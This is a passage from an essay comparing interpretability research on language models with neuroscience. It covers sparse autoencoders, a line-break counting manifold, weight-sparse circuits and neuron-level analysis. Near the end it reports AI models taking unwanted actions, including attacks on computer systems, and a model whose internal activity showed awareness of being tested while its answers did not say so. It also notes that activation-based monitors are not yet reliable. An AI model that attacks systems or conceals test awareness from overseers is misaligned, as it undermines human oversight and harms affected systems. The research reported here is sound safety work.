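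Hu and colleagues note that there are other ways to divide up a model's activity besides such features. When researchers train several sparse autoencoders on the same model, individual features may differ between autoencoders while the regions of state space they cover together stay the same. In that case, the population-level object is more reproducible than the individual features.

Sparse autoencoders also miss some of the information in a model's activity. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that replacing one layer's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, sparse autoencoders had done worse than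 a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

### Is a feature a population or a part?

A feature direction is population-level in the sense that it combines the activity of many units, and we can use it without knowing what any single unit does. The population vector and the ten patterns in the monkeys' cursor experiment are population-level in the same sense.

But researchers also use features as the parts of a circuit. They give each one a name, work out what activates it and trace which later features it affects. This is easiest with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what a whole layer does instead of reconstructing its activity. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then:

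effect = activation of the earlier feature × (d · e)

Here d is the direction that the earlier feature adds to the network's activity, and e is the direction that the later feature reads. The product d · e is a fixed connection strength that researchers can calculate from the weights alone.

Superposition complicates these connections. If a later feature reads the French direction in the two-unit example, its connection from French is 1, but it also has connections of −0.5 from code and from recipe, which exist only because three features share two units. WeightLens, a method from *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), therefore keeps only connections that are far stronger than the rest. It uses these to predict which tokens will activate a feature, then runs each token through the model to check.

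WeightLens did at least as well as methods based on large collections of recorded activity at describing features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It could not describe features that depend on context, so Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a second method, which uses recorded activity, to describe those. Even WeightLens requires training a transcoder first, so it can't analyze a network's own weights directly.

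Olah argues that a distributed representation can have interpretable parts. A language model might use three directions, each spread over many units, to represent the number, gender and size that a word conveys. Rotating the axes can align each direction with its own axis. The representation is still distributed in Olah's sense, because different directions represent independent facts about the word.

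A feature is therefore a population of units and also a node in a circuit, depending on which network we describe. Barack and Krakauer's distinction doesn't provide for this case. An account of features and their connections has the form of a Sherringtonian explanation, but its nodes are Hopfieldian objects. Researchers have to find out what the nodes are in an artificial network, whereas the cell is an obvious candidate in a brain.

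### How a language model counts characters

Features can still be too numerous to give a clear picture. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model receives only a series of tokens and cannot see the page, so it has to track how many characters are on the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In one prompt, the lines were 50 characters wide and the current one had 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop, so the line had to break.

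Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that by the third line the model usually predicted the breaks correctly. They also found ten features that tracked the character count. Each was active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. They compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

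Two or three of these features were usually active together, so the team suspected they were pieces of something continuous. They averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis to the averages. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance, and the averages formed a twisting curve within them. This curve is a manifold with one intrinsic dimension, the count, and about six embedding dimensions.

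When the team then removed these dimensions in an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where a line break came next. When they replaced the activity for a count of 42 characters with the average activity for other counts, they could change whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

The curve's shape helps to explain the comparison between count and width. In a simplified version, the model places a count of i characters at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle and a width of k characters at 2k degrees. An attention head rotates the count by 16 degrees, then measures how closely the two directions align:

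alignment = cos(2(k − i − 8)°)

The head's result is greatest when eight characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored the character count and line width along a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the result would keep growing as either number grew. The curve the model uses has more dimensions than a circle, which keeps neighbouring counts further apart. The model also uses several heads with different rotations, because one head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

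This explanation includes particular attention heads and their weights, but those heads act on a manifold, which is a population-level object. Researchers needed the manifold to understand what the connections were for, as they did with the fly's compass.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. They preferred the curve for parts of the analysis because features break a model into so many pieces and interactions, which they call a "complexity tax". They chose this population-level description because it was easier to follow, not because of measurement limits, since they could already record every activation. The interventions also show that the curve was accurate enough to control the model's behaviour.

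Counting suits this approach unusually well because researchers knew in advance that the model had to track a number, and they could sort its activity by that number. Gurnee and colleagues say the geometric method takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply to concepts that don't vary along a known scale. They also made little progress when they first tried to study the task without features. Outsiders can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, but *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* used a similar set-up on models with public weights and found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it places line breaks.

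### Training a network to have readable circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the network instead of the way it is described. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then had few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many units.

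The team tested the models on 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units and connections that could still do the task when everything else was held at its average activation. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's units from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

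One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The entire circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer has one unit that responds to any opening quotation mark and another whose activation is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. This is the kind of circuit-level explanation neuroscientists would like for a reflex.

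Another circuit determined whether the model closed a list with one bracket or two. It detected opening brackets and averaged that signal over all the preceding text, so a higher average indicated a list inside another list. The team realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which might fall below the threshold for a nested list. The full model and dense models of similar ability did fail in this way. The explanation therefore met Feynman's criterion, and it would earn the highest grade on Lindsay's scale because an experiment confirmed its prediction.

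Researchers had full access to both the sparse and the dense models and searched both in the same way, but found compact circuits only in the sparse ones. Measurement limits therefore can't explain the difference, which came from how training had organised the networks. A circuit-level explanation of this quality may require complete measurement, but whether a short one exists depends on the system.

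*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found a similar contrast for single weights. Researchers could state and check a meaning for many of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones.

The sparse models take far more compute to train and run than dense models of the same ability, and the OpenAI team doubts that they will ever match the best models. Nobody has yet scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, which it chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day. It has begun training sparse models to imitate dense ones layer by layer, but describes the results as preliminary.

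Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find simple parts in the weights of an ordinary dense network. It writes the weights as a sum of components, chosen so that any one input needs only a few. Suppose two units with activations a and b send 2a + b to one unit in the next layer and a + 2b to another. We can split these weights into two components:

- The first sends 1.5(a + b) to both units.
- The second sends 0.5(a − b) to the first unit and −0.5(a − b) to the other.

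The two components together give the original totals. If a and b are nearly equal on most inputs, the first component alone nearly gives the totals on those inputs. Every weight contributes to both components, so we would learn little by studying the weights one at a time. The components would be parts of a mechanism, but neither would be a single unit or connection. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* treats an interpretable way of dividing up dense weights as something researchers have yet to find.

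### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argued that researchers had been wrong to abandon neurons. Cammarata had helped find the circuit in an image network that first introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says no later neuron recovers it.

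Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in that network's late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with size and training data unchanged, at least 99 per cent of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. For Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when their activation is positive and one when it is negative. The estimate depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

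In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others studied a language model that routes each token through a few of its many groups of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen groups to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

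The remaining 7.8 per cent still amounts to 320 neurons per layer for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models of different sizes needed when each was allowed the same rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron has a clear role, the whole explanation may become too large for a person to follow as models grow.

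To answer the three observations that led researchers away from neurons, Shone and Dunlap look at what each neuron adds to the model's output. In one model, the same neuron adds "John" for the author of a Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Someone who looked only at what activates it would see two unrelated topics. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

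Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which confirmed that facts are distributed. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so this kind of distribution is compatible with the Sherringtonian view.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

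This return to single units partly fits the measurement-limits argument, since some researchers made it when they had full access and better tools, and earlier ratings of neurons may have reflected poor methods. But researchers could already read all the activations and weights in 2023. To explain the delay, the argument would have to count a shortage of good analysis as a measurement limit, and then it could explain almost any delay.

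### Whether to begin with parts

Olah had already made the general case for parts in 2022, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, which compares a trained network to a computer program whose original code is lost. The weights are like the program's instructions, and the activations are like its memory. An instruction such as "add 5 to x" means little until we know what x stands for, and we can likewise understand a weight only if we understand what it connects.

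Researchers can't examine every possible state of a network. Thirty features that are each present or absent can combine in more than a billion ways. If we can understand each feature separately, we only have to learn 30 meanings and how the features connect. Olah thinks neurons would be the most convenient parts, but the argument applies to any parts that we can understand independently. The explanation may still be long, since understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program.

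In representation engineering, researchers start with a model's activity as a whole. They record it in contrasting situations, such as honest and dishonest answers, and look for a direction that separates the two sets of activity. They can then monitor the model's activity along that direction, or add to it to change the model's behaviour. Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the approach under this name in 2023, citing Barack and Krakauer and aligning it with the Hopfieldian view.

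In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that scientists usually study complex systems from the top down, as meteorologists forecast the weather without tracking molecules. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph. A shorter account would omit the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also cite a team that spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-weight model used for a single task. Those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

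The point about unusual cases applies at least as strongly to representation engineering, because one direction for honesty leaves out far more than a circuit does. Olah also doesn't claim that a paragraph would be enough. The record was a better argument in May 2025 than it is now, because the studies of line breaks and sparse models came out that autumn and predictions from both held up.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, and conclude that organisation matters more than individual components. But a network can keep working after losing parts that each have a specific function, as the four-unit network in the previous section did.

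### Priorities in December 2026

The largest laboratories have become less committed to complete explanations. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve more directly. Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to concentrate on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these produce behaviour, but now gives more weight to work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

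Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of the reasons for the change concern what the team needs to know. AI models have taken unwanted actions, including attacks on real computer systems, and people need to find out why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it.

One method that suits these aims translates activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's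 activity indicated that it was being tested but its written answers didn't mention this. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The method describes a whole pattern of activity without identifying the units involved, so it doesn't explain the mechanism. Researchers had access to every weight but chose this method because they wanted to know what a model was representing at a particular moment. Their choice is good evidence that researchers' aims can lead to population-level description. It is weaker evidence about how the models work, because a team that needs answers within 18 months may reasonably accept a description without an explanation.

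### What carries over to brains

Researchers who explain artificial networks by populations show that people can choose such explanations without a measurement problem, but not that neuroscientists with complete data would have made the same choice. The two fields also share ideas. Elhage and colleagues discuss population codes, Gurnee and colleagues compare their features to place cells, and Zou and colleagues cite the Hopfieldian view. The similarity between the fields' explanations is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached them independently.

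Some reasons for explaining a language model through populations may come from its design. Elhage and colleagues point out that in parts of a transformer, we could rotate all the directions of activity and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. No single axis has a special meaning there, so researchers have to look for directions. We couldn't do the same to a brain, because each neuron is a cell that fires its own spikes and the body has to build and feed every connection.

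Work on the sparse models showed that training and architecture shape which explanation works, and brains differ from both kinds of network. Brains are sparsely connected, which might make them more like the readable sparse models. But a neuron in the cortex still has thousands of inputs, while a unit in the quotation-mark circuit has only a few connections. The sparse models may therefore be a better guide to a fly's small circuits than to a monkey's cortex.

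Hu and colleagues point out that mechanisms found in models can still supply hypotheses about the world, and the line-break study suggests one. Mammals have neurons called boundary cells that fire when the animal is a certain distance from a wall, much as some of the model's features respond to the distance from the end of a line. A brain might calculate that distance by shifting one curve of activity against another, as the model's attention heads do. Neuroscientists could look for the two curves in recordings they can already make, but they would need a map of the wiring between the recorded cells to find the connections that shift them.
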